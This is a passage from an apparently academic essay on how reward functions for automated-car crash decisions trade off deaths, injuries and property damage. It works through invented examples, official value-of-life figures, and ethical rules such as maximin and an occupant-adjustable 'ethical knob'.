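| What the car hits | Pedestrian, at 26 km/h | Empty parked car, at 47 km/h |
| Who is at risk | Pedestrian | Car's occupant |
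| Probability of death | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Probability of serious injury | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Property damage | €1,000 | €20,000 |

The invented 2% risk of death for the pedestrian at 26 km/h falls within the range of the published estimates: 0.5% from Monfort and Mueller's formula, 1% from the German curve, and about 3.4% from extrapolating the pooled curve of Hussain and colleagues down to that speed. The 30% risk of serious injury is high. It is close to Monfort and Mueller's figure for moderate injury or worse, and two and a half times their figure for serious injury or worse.

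By Joksch's formula, the occupant's risk of death is 0.2% if the parked car has the same mass as the moving one, and about 0.6% if the parked car is twice as heavy. A value of 0.5% would suit a parked van.

### Ways to reward survival

The designer has to calculate survival from the same risk curve, so it is not a separate measurement. Different ways of including it in the reward can still favour different manoeuvres.

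One option is to give the agent a bonus for ending the episode alive. This suits a video game, where the agent is the character on the screen, but in a car "the agent" usually means whoever is inside, so the bonus leaves out everyone else. If braking straight puts the occupant in no danger, the agent always earns the bonus by doing so, but earns it only 99.5% of the time by steering into the parked car. It therefore learns to brake straight and hit the pedestrian, although her risk of death is four times the risk the occupant would face in the parked-car collision.

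Kim and colleagues' reward has the same bias, even without a bonus. It subtracts only the injury score of the agent's own driver, so the other driver's injuries don't lower it. An agent in a heavy car would therefore get a higher reward for hitting a small car than a truck at the same closing speed, because the small car changes the heavy car's velocity less. Choosing which injuries to measure thus also decides how much to protect the car's occupants, which is a moral question.

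The designer could instead give the bonus only if everyone survives. Suppose one manoeuvre exposes three people to a 10% risk of death each, while another exposes one person to a 28% risk. If the three risks are independent, everyone survives the first with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and the second with probability 0.72, so the agent chooses the first. With a penalty of one point for each death, it would choose the second, because the expected number of deaths is 0.28 instead of 0.30. The agent also loses the whole bonus if one person dies, so one certain death and five certain deaths reduce the reward equally.

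The everyone-survives bonus also depends on whether people's risks are linked. If the three people are in one car and will either all live or all die, the probability that everyone survives rises from 0.729 to 0.9, but the expected number of deaths is still 0.30. A designer who wants each life to count should use the penalty for each death.

A continuous version adds up each person's probability of survival. If the sum covers everyone in the scene, it equals the number of people minus the expected deaths, so it ranks the manoeuvres exactly as the penalty for each death does. If it covers only the people the car hits, it rewards the network for hitting people. Hitting three people who each have a 90% chance of survival then earns 2.7 points, compared with zero for hitting nobody.

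The car's occupant may also risk more than one collision. Geisslinger and colleagues combine these risks as 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂), with another factor for each further collision. Two risks of 50% therefore combine to 75%, whereas adding them would give 100%, meaning certain death.

### Repair cost, crash energy or a flat penalty

Repair cost is the most direct measure of property damage, and its unit is easy to understand. To calculate it, the designer needs a table of prices by vehicle type, point of contact and speed. This table introduces the bias that Goodall described, because it makes the cheaper of two cars the better one to hit. Repair cost also stops rising once a car is destroyed. If the parked car is worth €20,000 and the crash at 47 km/h already destroys it, hitting it at 80 km/h adds nothing to the cost.

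Crash energy is easier to calculate. For two objects that move together after the impact, the energy that goes into bending and breaking things is:

E = ½ · m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · v²

If both cars in the parked-car example weigh 1,500 kg, hitting the parked one absorbs about 63 kilojoules, while hitting a 75 kg pedestrian absorbs 1.9 kilojoules. Converting energy into euros at a fixed rate would be inaccurate, because the example's invented costs work out to about €320 per kilojoule for the parked car and €520 for the pedestrian. Using crash energy as a general measure of harm would be worse, since the pedestrian's low weight would make hitting her look 33 times less serious than hitting the parked car.

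Some designers use a flat penalty for any collision, whatever its speed. In ordinary driving, this teaches the car to avoid crashes. But when a crash is unavoidable, all manoeuvres that lead to a single collision get the same penalty, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, except that discounting slightly favours a later impact. The agent otherwise has no reason to brake before it hits something. Porav and Newman trained one version of their car on a related reward, which subtracts one point for each person involved in a collision. This reward accounts for the number of people but not the speed, so a crash at 10 km/h gets the same penalty as one at 80 km/h involving the same number of people.

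Geisslinger and colleagues leave property damage out of their harm measure because they hold that personal injury must always come first. A planner with no other term for damage would therefore treat a scratched bumper and a wrecked car as equally bad if nobody is hurt.

### Counting the same harm twice

Injury and property damage both increase with impact speed, so a reward with a term for each can penalise speed twice. Vakili and colleagues designed a reward with an injury term based on collision speed and the vulnerability of whoever is hit, and a damage term based on collision speed and angle. Including speed in both terms is not in itself a mistake, because fast crashes injure people and wreck cars, and a designer may want to count both.

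The trouble starts when the damage term is really a score for how bad the crash was overall. Suppose a designer subtracts 100 points for a death, which in the parked-car example makes an expected penalty of 2 points for hitting the pedestrian and 0.5 for hitting the parked car. (This leaves out serious injuries to keep the sums short.) The designer then adds a severity score of v²/1,000, with v in km/h:

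| | Brake straight | Brake and steer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for death | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Severity score from speed | 0.68 | 2.21 |
| Total penalty | 2.68 | 2.71 |

The best manoeuvre switches from steering to braking, and the car hits the pedestrian. If the designer meant the score to cover injuries as well as damage, the danger to the occupant now counts twice, in the 0.50, which accounts for the car's protection, and in the 2.21, which doesn't. The pedestrian's danger also counts twice, but her second penalty is small because it depends only on speed and doesn't account for her having no car around her.

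A designer can check whether the property term also counts injury by imagining the same crash with nobody in either vehicle. The repairs would cost the same, so the property penalty should not change. If the designer thinks it should be lower, the penalty includes some injury, and that part belongs in the injury term.

Other terms can fail in the opposite way, by not measuring the harm they are named after. Vakili and colleagues' passenger risk term penalises sharp acceleration, harsh braking and extreme steering. These can throw passengers around, but the term doesn't measure the chance that a crash injures them. It also penalises hard braking, which in the parked-car example cuts the speed of impact with the pedestrian from 60 to 26 km/h. The researchers report that their agent still braked hard in emergencies because the collision penalties were larger.

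### Sampled outcomes and expected harm

After a simulated collision, the designer can turn the probabilities of death and injury into a reward in two ways. The first is to sample an outcome and base the reward on it. When the car brakes straight, for example, the program draws a random number so that the pedestrian dies in 2% of runs, is seriously injured in 30%, and is not seriously hurt in the other 68%. The second is to subtract the expected harm every time, including 0.02 times the penalty for a death in this example.

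Both methods give the same average reward, and because a Q-value is an average, they also give the same best policy. Sampling adds no information about crashes, because it draws from the same risk curve. If the pedestrian's true risk of death were 0.5% instead of 2%, both methods would overstate it fourfold. Sampling also adds noise, which slows learning. For example, if the car brakes straight in 50 runs, there is a 36% chance that the pedestrian survives all of them.

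Sampling is more useful when the reward depends on several people at once. If the bonus is given only when everyone survives, the designer can draw linked outcomes for people in the same car and check whether anyone died. Calculating the expected bonus directly would require a formula for how their risks are linked.

A fixed cut-off is a poor substitute for either method. If the program counts a pedestrian as dead when hit above 50 km/h and unharmed below that, hitting her at 49 km/h scores the same as hitting her at 26 km/h, even though her risk of death on the German curve is over seven times as high at 49 km/h.

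A reward based on expected harm can count the probability of a collision twice. A planner like the one by Geisslinger and colleagues evaluates a path before the car takes it, so it multiplies the harm of a collision by the probability that the collision will happen. In a simulator, the reward arrives after the car has hit or missed someone, and training averages over the runs. If a swerve hits the pedestrian in half of all runs, the average already includes that probability. If the designer copies the planner's formula and multiplies by one half again, the network will learn that the swerve is only half as dangerous to her as it is.

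## Setting the exchange rate between lives, injuries and property

A deep Q-network learns from one number per step, so the designer has to combine the expected deaths, the expected injuries and the repair bill into a single reward. The usual way is a weighted sum:

R = −(w_D · D + w_I · I + w_P · C)

D is the expected number of deaths, I is the expected number of serious injuries that people survive, and C is the property damage in thousands of euros. Each w is a reward weight.

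The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If w_D is 1,000, w_P is 1 and damage is measured in thousands of euros, the agent treats one death and €1 million of damage as equally bad, even if the designer never thought of the weights as prices. Suppose a designer instead scales damage from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for €50,000, keeps w_P at 1 and sets w_D to 10. That values a death at €500,000. If a colleague later changes the scale so that 1 stands for €10,000, the value of a death drops to €100,000, even though w_D is unchanged.

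Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reprints a table of such numbers from a Google patent. In the table's example, a car is stuck behind a truck and could move over to see the traffic light better. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, colliding with an oncoming vehicle 20,000, interfering with a planned right turn 50, and losing a camera's view 10. Interfering with the turn counts as much as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples, but any car that used them would weigh those two risks at that rate.

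Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant doesn't change how the manoeuvres rank, though it can affect how well a network trains. If every reward becomes ten times as large, so does every Q-value, and the manoeuvres stay in the same order. Three weights therefore set only two independent exchange rates, and a weight of 1,000 for a death can't be interpreted without knowing the other weights and their units.

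Adding a constant to the reward at every step is riskier. If braking straight lasts four steps longer than steering, a bonus of 6 points per step gives braking an extra 24 points, which can reverse the choice between them.

### The switching point

In the parked-car example, suppose the designer subtracts 1 point per €1,000 of damage, 100 per serious injury and 1,000 per death. Leaving out discounting, the costs are:

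| | Brake straight | Brake and steer |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.02 · 1,000 = 20 | 0.005 · 1,000 = 5 |
| Serious injury | 0.30 · 100 = 30 | 0.05 · 100 = 5 |
| Property | 1 | 20 |
| Total cost | 51 | 30 |

The car steers into the parked car. Multiplying both human weights by k, with the property weight fixed, shows how much this choice depends on the weights. Braking straight then costs 50k + 1 and steering costs 10k + 20. The two are equal when 40k = 19, so k = 0.475. Below about €475,000 per death (and €47,500 per serious injury), the car brakes straight and hits the pedestrian to reduce property damage.

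That is the switching point if both human weights change together. More generally, the two manoeuvres cost the same when

0.015 · w_D + 0.25 · w_I = 19

and the car steers whenever the left side is larger. With the serious-injury weight at 100, the left side is at least 25, so the car steers even if a death costs nothing. With the death weight at 1,000, the car switches at an injury weight of 16, or €16,000 per serious injury. In this crash, most of the pedestrian's protection comes from the injury weight. If the designer left injuries out and counted only deaths, the car would hit her at any value below about €1.27 million per death.

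The switching point also depends on the injury risk curve. With Monfort and Mueller's lower risks for the pedestrian (0.5% for death and 11.5% for a serious injury that she survives) and everything else unchanged, including the weights, the penalty for braking straight falls to 5 + 11.5 + 1 = 17.5, so the car hits her. The switching point rises from €475,000 to about €2.9 million per death. The choice of curve therefore matters more than whether a life counts for €1 million or €2 million.

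### Official values

Governments already put a monetary value on preventing a death, usually the value of a statistical life, to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes grow.

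US agencies value injuries at fractions of that amount. The *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, values a moderate injury at 0.047 of a death, a serious injury at 0.105, a severe injury at 0.266 and a critical injury at 0.593. These fractions cover lost quality of life, and the agency adds medical bills, lost productivity and other economic costs separately.

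British figures are much lower. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* (the table itself is labelled 2023 prices) gives about £2.4 million for a death and £271,000 for a serious injury. The OECD pooled studies from around the world. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives values in 2022 dollars for the United States and the European Union, and its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* summarises the range for poorer countries.

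| Source | Death | Serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, with the FMCSA fraction | $14.2 million | $1.49 million |
| Transport Scotland, Great Britain | £2.41 million | £271,000 |
| OECD, United States | $8.5 million | – |
| OECD, European Union | $8.4 million | – |
| OECD, low- and middle-income countries | about $1 million | – |

Both national sources put a serious injury at roughly a tenth of a death, close to the ratio in the parked-car example. Estimates of the value of a death vary much more, even for the United States in 2022, where the US department's figure is $12.5 million and the OECD's is $8.5 million.

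Such differences can change which manoeuvre the car chooses. If we use the lower, published risks for the pedestrian, and repairs cost 1,000 in local currency after braking straight and 20,000 after steering, the American values give a penalty of 243 points for braking straight and 166 for steering, so the car steers. With the British values, the penalties are 44.2 and 45.6, so the car brakes straight and hits the pedestrian. The British margin is tiny, though a slightly more expensive repair after steering would widen it. Yet the two cars have the same network design and physics, and both take their reward weights from an official source.

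The value varies between countries partly because incomes differ. The OECD recommends scaling it in proportion to a country's income per head, so a country with half the EU's income would use about $4.2 million. That may suit a government comparing its road budget with its citizens' willingness to pay. But if a car sold in several countries used values scaled this way, it would give pedestrians in the poorer countries less protection. The OECD accepts that a single value can be better for a group of countries with common policies, and it advises against adjusting for age or gender. In the United States, the department applies one value to everyone, regardless of age or income.

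When copying official numbers, it is easy to mistake a cost per crash for a cost per person. FMCSA puts the cost of a fatal crash involving a large truck at about $15.2 million and that of an injury crash at about $327,000, a ratio of 47 to 1. The ratio is so high because injury crashes include many minor injuries, so using it would undervalue a serious injury. It is also easy to count damage twice, because the agency's costs per crash already include property damage and delays.

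### Surveys, experts and trial and error

A designer could instead ask the public. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, want developers to draw the moral attributes of a crash decision from society and refine them repeatedly. They also want the result written as an explicit goal function that people can inspect and change, because they doubt that humans can properly control values embedded in a neural network.

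According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), willingness-to-pay surveys have not consistently produced answers that grow in proportion to the risk. Suppose someone would pay $1,000 to remove a one in 10,000 risk of death and $1,200 to remove a risk twice as large. The first answer implies $10 million per death and the second $6 million. A survey designer could therefore change the weight on a death by millions of dollars by choosing which risk to ask about.

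Experts can set the weights directly. For the safety metric in his three-phase proposal, Goodall suggested starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine and organ transplants. But expert designs can produce exchange rates that nobody argued for. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* uses squared factorials to make severe collisions count for much more than mild ones. For the numbers 1 to 5, squared factorials are 1, 4, 36, 576 and 14,400. If those were the weights for five injury levels, one injury at the top level would count as much as 25 at the level below or 400 at the level below that. On the FMCSA scale, each step from moderate to critical multiplies the cost by between 2.2 and 2.6. Giving severe injuries extra weight is reasonable, but that aim doesn't determine how large the factor should be.

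The remaining method is to adjust the weights until the car behaves well. In the version Goodall describes, developers calibrate the magnitudes so that the car's driving seems reasonable and predictable. This can catch an obviously bad weight, but it can't identify a good one. In the parked-car example with its original risks, a car that values a death at €500,000 and one that values it at €50 million both steer. Repeated tests of that crash would show only that the value is above €475,000. The two cars will behave differently in some other crash, which the developers may not have tested.

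Official values seem the best starting point of the four, mainly because their methods are public and someone outside the company has reviewed them, though they may not suit every purpose.

### A statistical life and a person in the road

The US Department of Transportation defines the value of a statistical life as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The department says the figure values reductions in risk rather than life as such.

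Most of the American evidence comes from studies that estimate how much more employers pay for riskier jobs, after allowing for other differences between the jobs. The department averaged nine such studies to get its 2013 value of $9.1 million. Their estimates included $7.2 million and $12.8 million. It had rejected two other studies as implausibly high, one of them at $36 million. Earlier analysts had used a victim's expected earnings, which the department now regards as too low because people value their families and friends for more than their pay.

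The department warns that this value, which is based on small risks, doesn't hold for much larger ones. At $10 million per death, a person would pay $200,000 to remove a 2% risk of death, the risk the pedestrian faces in the parked-car example when the car brakes straight. Few people could pay that, so their behaviour at small risks is poor evidence of what they would give up to avoid large ones.

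Goodall also objects that governments use the value of a statistical life to prevent anticipated deaths, not to decide whether to rescue miners already trapped underground. Paying $9.4 million, the US figure he cites, doesn't make it legal to kill someone. By the time the car chooses, the pedestrian is a particular person standing in the road. She also isn't compensated for the risk, as a worker in a dangerous job is through higher pay.

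The defence is that the designer chooses the weights long before any crash, when each road user has only a very small chance of being in one, and the value is meant for that kind of risk. A highway department does much the same when it decides that a stretch of road doesn't justify a barrier, knowing that somebody may die there but, like the car's designer, not knowing who.

This seems right for the choice of weights, but it works less well for people who only walk. They take on the added risk but, unlike people who also drive, get little of the savings from cheaper crashes.

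The value of a statistical life also matters only when the car weighs people against property or delay. If both manoeuvres caused the same property damage, their penalties would be 50k and 10k plus the same amount, so the car would steer at any positive k. When it chooses between harms to different people, the choice depends on the relative weights of death and injury and on the decision to add up everyone's harm.

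Goodall suggests making the value of a life rise exponentially as death becomes more likely, to match the way people respond to a victim in immediate danger. This weighting can favour choices with more expected deaths. Suppose the weight on a death is 1,000 · 10^p, where p is the person's risk, so it rises from 1,000 at zero risk to 10,000 when death is certain. One certain death then adds a penalty of 10,000 points. A 10% risk to one person adds 0.1 · 1,259, or about 126 points, so exposing 79 people to that risk is penalised slightly less than one certain death, even though almost eight of them would be expected to die.

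The exponential weight also means that the reward has to use the probability of death from the risk curve. Randomly drawing whether each person dies in the simulation no longer works, because a death looks the same whether the risk was 2% or 90%.

### Whether one scale can hold every harm

Goodall found a single scale for harm problematic, but thought that a car couldn't evaluate its risks without some ethical guidance. A stronger objection is that no correct scale exists. Many people can't say whether it is worse to die or to live with a severe lifelong injury. If the two were equally bad, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But adding €100 to the injured person's compensation doesn't help these people decide, which suggests that the two harms aren't equal and that neither is clearly worse.

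A reward function gives every outcome a number, so it has to treat any two outcomes as equal or rank one above the other. Geisslinger and colleagues tried to avoid this by declining to judge whether death or a life-limiting injury is worse. But their harm measure, the probability of a serious injury or worse, counts a death and a survivable serious injury the same, which sets the exchange rate between them at 1. A planner that uses this measure will choose a manoeuvre with a 10% risk of death over one with a 12% risk of a broken pelvis.

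The usual reply is that the car has to do something, and its actions across enough different crashes will imply some exchange rate, so it is better to choose the rate openly. This is a good argument for writing the number down, but it doesn't prove that the number is correct.

A more modest reply is to use a range of exchange rates instead of a single number. People who can't say whether a death is as bad as five serious injuries or fifty may still agree that it is worse than one and less bad than a million. If the car would do the same thing at every rate in the range, their disagreement doesn't affect what it does in that crash. If its choice changes within the range, the choice depends on a value judgement that people haven't settled and that more training can't settle.

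### Adding up harm to different people

A weighted sum counts five deaths as five times as bad as one. The philosopher John Taurek challenged this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He argued that nobody experiences five deaths, since each person loses only their own life. He said he would toss a coin to choose between saving one stranger and saving five.

However, if each person matters, it seems necessary to count how many would be hit. Suppose the car must hit either one person or two, and the risk to each is the same. If the second person in the pair makes no difference to the choice, her death is given no weight. Suppose also that six people know a car must hit either one of them or the other five, but not who will be in which group. Each has a five in six chance of being in the larger group, so all six would want the car to spare it.

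That argument holds only if everybody is equally likely to be in each position, and on real roads they aren't. Goodall discusses another patent, in which a car on a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car keeps further from the truck and closer to the small car. This reduces the total danger, but over millions of miles drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and none of them agreed to the change.

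A designer can respond by adding terms for fairness. The cost function of Geisslinger and colleagues includes the average risk, the differences between people's risks, and the worst harm that anyone could suffer. These terms can stop a planner from concentrating risk on one person. They also need weights, so the designer has to decide how much extra total risk is acceptable for a given gain in equality. The designer also has to decide how to share risk between a car's occupants and people outside it.

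### Many small losses against one death

If the reward function deducts 1,000 points for a death and 1 point for every €1,000 of damage, a death counts the same as €1 million of damage. Training maximises the average reward over many runs, so minor damage spread across many crashes can outweigh a death. A policy that saves €20 of damage per run but kills one extra person in every 100,000 runs saves €2 million for each extra death. That is more than the €1 million that a death counts for, so the network will learn the policy.

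The problem is more obvious when time is also given a dollar value. Goodall cites US government values, including $9.4 million for preventing a death and $13.30 for an hour of a traveller's time. At those rates, preventing one death is worth as much as avoiding about 707,000 hours, or 81 years, of delay. A fleet that saved one minute on each of 43 million trips could cause one more death and still show a net benefit.

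T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gave a well-known example against this sort of adding up. A technician at a television station is trapped and in severe pain, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match for a huge audience. Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable. By the same reasoning, preventing one-minute delays could not justify a death, however many people would be delayed.

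Alastair Norcross defended adding up small harms and weighing them against deaths in *Comparing Harms* (1997), partly by pointing to speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, but most people accept a higher one for convenience. If they are right to accept it, then many small benefits can outweigh some deaths.

A critic of the sum can answer that people accept a small risk to themselves for their own convenience, which differs from sacrificing one person for the convenience of everyone else. But almost all of a car's decisions involve only small risks. If no amount of convenience could justify any added risk of death, the car could never be driven. A strict priority for people over property has a similar difficulty, because it would require wrecking any number of empty vehicles to lower someone's risk by one in a billion.

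Scanlon's objection is therefore most persuasive where someone faces a large risk and the other losses are only money, as in the parked-car example. There, it gives the designer a reason to set the human weights well above the switching point, but it doesn't determine how far above.

### How to report the weights

A paper that lists its weights as 1, 100 and 1,000 tells readers very little unless it also gives the units and the choices that follow. For the parked-car example, a more useful report would look like this:

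| What to report | Value |
|---|---|
| One death, in property damage | €1 million |
| One serious injury, in property damage | €100,000 |
| One death, in serious injuries | 10 |
| Choice at these weights | Steer into the parked car |
| Switching point, both human weights scaled together | €475,000 per death |
| Switching point, injury weight alone | €16,000 per serious injury |
| Switching point, death weight alone | None |
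| Switching point with Monfort and Mueller's risks for the pedestrian, both human weights scaled | €2.9 million per death |

Someone without technical training can use the first three rows to object to the values. The last row shows that the choice is less certain than the €475,000 figure makes it seem.

The designer should also test a range of weights, as economists already do with the official figures. The US Department of Transportation requires high and low estimates alongside the main one, and the OECD recommends checking how far a result depends on its key assumptions. For a crash policy, the range might run from €1 million to €15 million per death, which roughly covers the official values above. The car steers across this whole range with the original risks, but with the published risks it steers only from €2.9 million upwards and hits the pedestrian below that.

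Each exchange rate needs its own training run, because what a network learns at one rate can't be used to infer what it would have learned at another. In a scene as small as this one, the designer can calculate the best choice by hand. With thousands of scenes, a practical report would give the share of scenes in which the chosen manoeuvre changes within the range of exchange rates, and describe each of those scenes.

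## Dividing protection between occupants and people outside the car

In the parked-car example, braking in a straight line endangers the pedestrian and steering endangers the car's occupant. The weights so far subtract 1,000 points for a death, whoever dies. A designer could instead favour either occupants or people outside the car, or consider only the person who would fare worst.

### Four rules as formulas

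Let H_i(a) be the expected harm to person i if the car takes manoeuvre a, and P(a) the property damage in thousands of euros. With the earlier weights, braking straight gives the pedestrian a harm of 20 + 30 = 50, and steering gives the occupant a harm of 5 + 5 = 10. Each rule assigns a penalty to a manoeuvre, and the reward is the negative of that penalty.

- Equal weights: cost(a) = Σ H_i(a) + P(a), summed over everyone.
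- Extra weight for occupants: cost(a) = m · Σ H_i(a) for occupants + Σ H_i(a) for everyone else + P(a), with m above 1.
- Extra weight for vulnerable road users: cost(a) = u · Σ H_i(a) for vulnerable road users + Σ H_i(a) for everyone else + P(a), with u above 1.
- Maximin: cost(a) = max H_i(a), the harm to whoever is worst off.

| Rule | Brake straight | Brake and steer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
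| Equal weights | 50 + 1 = 51 | 10 + 20 = 30 | Steer |
| Occupants count double (m = 2) | 51 | 20 + 20 = 40 | Steer |
| Occupants count four times (m = 4) | 51 | 40 + 20 = 60 | Hit the pedestrian |
| Vulnerable road users count double (u = 2) | 100 + 1 = 101 | 30 | Steer |
| Maximin | 50 | 10 | Steer |

With an occupant multiplier of m, the penalty for steering is 10m + 20, so the car steers only if m is below 3.1. Without the repair bills, it would steer for any m below 5. Between those two values, the pedestrian's harm is still larger than the occupant's weighted harm, and the car hits her only because that saves €19,000 in repairs. A designer who chose m = 4 to weigh occupants against pedestrians may not have intended repair bills to decide the outcome.

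Equal weights don't always protect the person outside. Each additional occupant adds 10 points to the penalty for steering, so a car with three people inside still steers (a penalty of 50, against 51 for hitting the pedestrian), but a car with four hits her. With Monfort and Mueller's lower risks for the pedestrian, even a car with one occupant hits her. A multiplier u above about 1.76 would make that car steer instead.

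If the only reason for the multiplier u is that pedestrians are unprotected, it counts that twice, because the injury risk curve already accounts for it. But a designer may also think that people who bring a heavy, fast machine onto the street should bear more of the danger it creates, which no risk curve includes.

### The maximin rule

In 2017, the philosopher Derek Leben proposed that automated cars use maximin, a rule based on John Rawls's principle that a just arrangement makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) tested the idea on a crash in which going straight kills one pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, while swerving kills each of three passers-by with a probability of 0.6. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because the expected number is 0.9 for going straight and 1.8 for swerving. A maximin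 car swerves, because this reduces the highest individual risk of death from 0.9 to 0.6.

Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Rawls asked which rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who might turn out to be any of the four people in this crash has an average risk of death of 22.5% if the car goes straight and 45% if it swerves, and would surely prefer the car to go straight. Contissa and colleagues think maximin is more plausible when the injuries are certain but differ in severity. If the car must paralyse either both legs of one person or one leg of each of three people, they see a case for sparing the first person, but call this conclusion very debatable.

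In the parked-car example, maximin has a clear advantage over the weighted sums because the car steers with either set of risks and any number of occupants. It does so because the maximin formula includes neither property loss nor the number of people harmed. For the same reason, the car would inflict a harm of 49 on each of a hundred people rather than a harm of 50 on one.

Maximin is also hard to train correctly, because penalising the worst harm in each run can teach the network the wrong choice. Suppose swerving hits one bystander in half of all runs and a different bystander in the other half, with a harm of 50 each time, so each person's expected harm is 25. Braking hits a third person in every run, with a harm of 40. Leben's rule, as Contissa and colleagues describe it, compares expected harms, so the car should swerve. But if the simulator subtracts the worst harm after each run,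 the average penalty is 50 for swerving and 40 for braking, so the network learns to brake. To follow the rule as described, the designer would have to estimate each person's expected harm before taking the maximum.

### The ethical knob

Contissa and colleagues propose an ethical knob that would let the passenger choose among three settings. In egoistic mode, the car always protects its passengers at the expense of others. In altruistic mode, it always sacrifices its passengers to save others. In impartial mode, all lives count the same and the car minimises the number of deaths, using a default or a random choice to break ties. In the parked-car example, a car in egoistic mode would hit the pedestrian however small the risk to its occupant, as if m were infinite.

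Since real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously from 0 to 1. Its position x is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of a third party's. The car multiplies each person's weight by their probability of death and chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5 and going straight would kill a third party with a probability of 0.9. With the knob at 0.6, the result is 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the third party's risk were 0.7, the result for going straight would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

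By this formula, the car in the parked-car example hits the pedestrian once x passes 0.8, when the occupant's life counts more than four times as much as hers. The formula covers only deaths. If a designer adds injuries and property, raising x also lowers the pedestrian's weight relative to the repair bill, because the two weights always sum to 1. With both weights doubled, so that the middle position matches the equal-weights rule, the car switches to hitting the pedestrian at x = 0.675, where the occupant counts only about 2.1 times as much as the pedestrian, rather than 3.1 times. The multiplier m avoids this problem because it leaves the pedestrian's weight unchanged.

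A knob also takes more work to add to a learned policy than to a written rule, because each setting needs its own training run unless the designer includes the setting in the state and varies it during training. Researchers have trained deep Q-networks both with a knob and with a maximin reward.

### Whether owners should choose

Contissa and colleagues' main argument for the knob is legal. A driver who stays on course to save their own life, and kills several pedestrians, may be able to plead necessity, a defence that can excuse harm done to escape a serious danger. A programmer who writes the same choice into a car is in no danger, so it is doubtful whether the defence applies. The knob returns the choice to the person whose life is at stake, though that passenger could still have to pay compensation. In a crash that threatens only people outside the car, the setting makes no difference,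 and Contissa and colleagues think the car should minimise deaths.

They also expect people to accept automated cars more readily if the cars reflect their own moral convictions, and note that an owner could change the setting when a child is on board. They cite Jason Millar, who argues that a machine that carries out moral choices acts as a proxy for its user, so designers should leave those choices to the user where possible.

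The comparison with a driver is weaker than it looks, because someone who sets a knob decides calmly and in advance, as a programmer does, and for every future crash. Contissa and colleagues accept part of this point. They argue that, because the passenger chooses in advance, the law could no longer treat staying on course more leniently than swerving.

Extreme settings are a more serious problem. If a passenger values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's, the car will kill the stranger for certain to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues want legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting can be, and would hold the manufacturer liable as well if the knob allowed an illegal choice. They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. Higher premiums would discourage some owners but let richer ones buy priority over pedestrians, who cannot choose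 a setting.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 for one mandatory setting, because personal settings would lead to results that nobody wants. The parked-car example shows how. Suppose everyone is equally likely to be the occupant or the pedestrian in such a crash. A person's risk of death then depends on their own car's setting when they ride and on other people's settings when they walk:

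| | Others choose impartial | Others choose egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| I choose impartial | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| I choose egoistic | 0% | 1% |

Choosing the egoistic setting lowers a person's own risk by 0.25 percentage points, whatever others choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 1%, four times what it would be if everyone chose the impartial setting. This prisoner's dilemma is a good reason for a common rule, at least for people who both ride and walk. A knob can't solve it unless the law removes most of the egoistic half of its range.

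### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans and colleagues propose a framework that can accommodate several of these rules. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves simply by being near it. The strength of a claim depends on how a manoeuvre would affect that person's welfare. The car then gives the claim a weight, called a valence, based on how the person fits criteria for what the public finds acceptable, such as age group, gender or type of road user. When claims conflict, a "mitigation profile" determines how the car responds and whose claim it favours.

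A designer could turn this into a reward by multiplying each person's harm by a valence. A valence of 2 for pedestrians would be the same as u = 2, and a high valence for occupants would be the same as a high m. The theory separates how much a person stands to lose from how much priority the public would give them, whereas a single weight combines the two. Critics of a car's behaviour could then see which of the two they disagree with.

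However, the separation doesn't protect people to whom the public gives a low valence. If the public cared little for pedestrians and their valence fell below 0.58, the car in the parked-car example would hit the pedestrian, even though her claim is five times as strong as the occupant's. Applying the theory also requires reliable evidence of what the public accepts.

### What people say they want

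The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which reports six online surveys of US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, average approval for sacrificing the passenger was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and rose with the number saved.

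People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with another person, such as a family member. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers was 50, compared with 19 for one that sacrifices them to save more pedestrians. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided points between types of car. The car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

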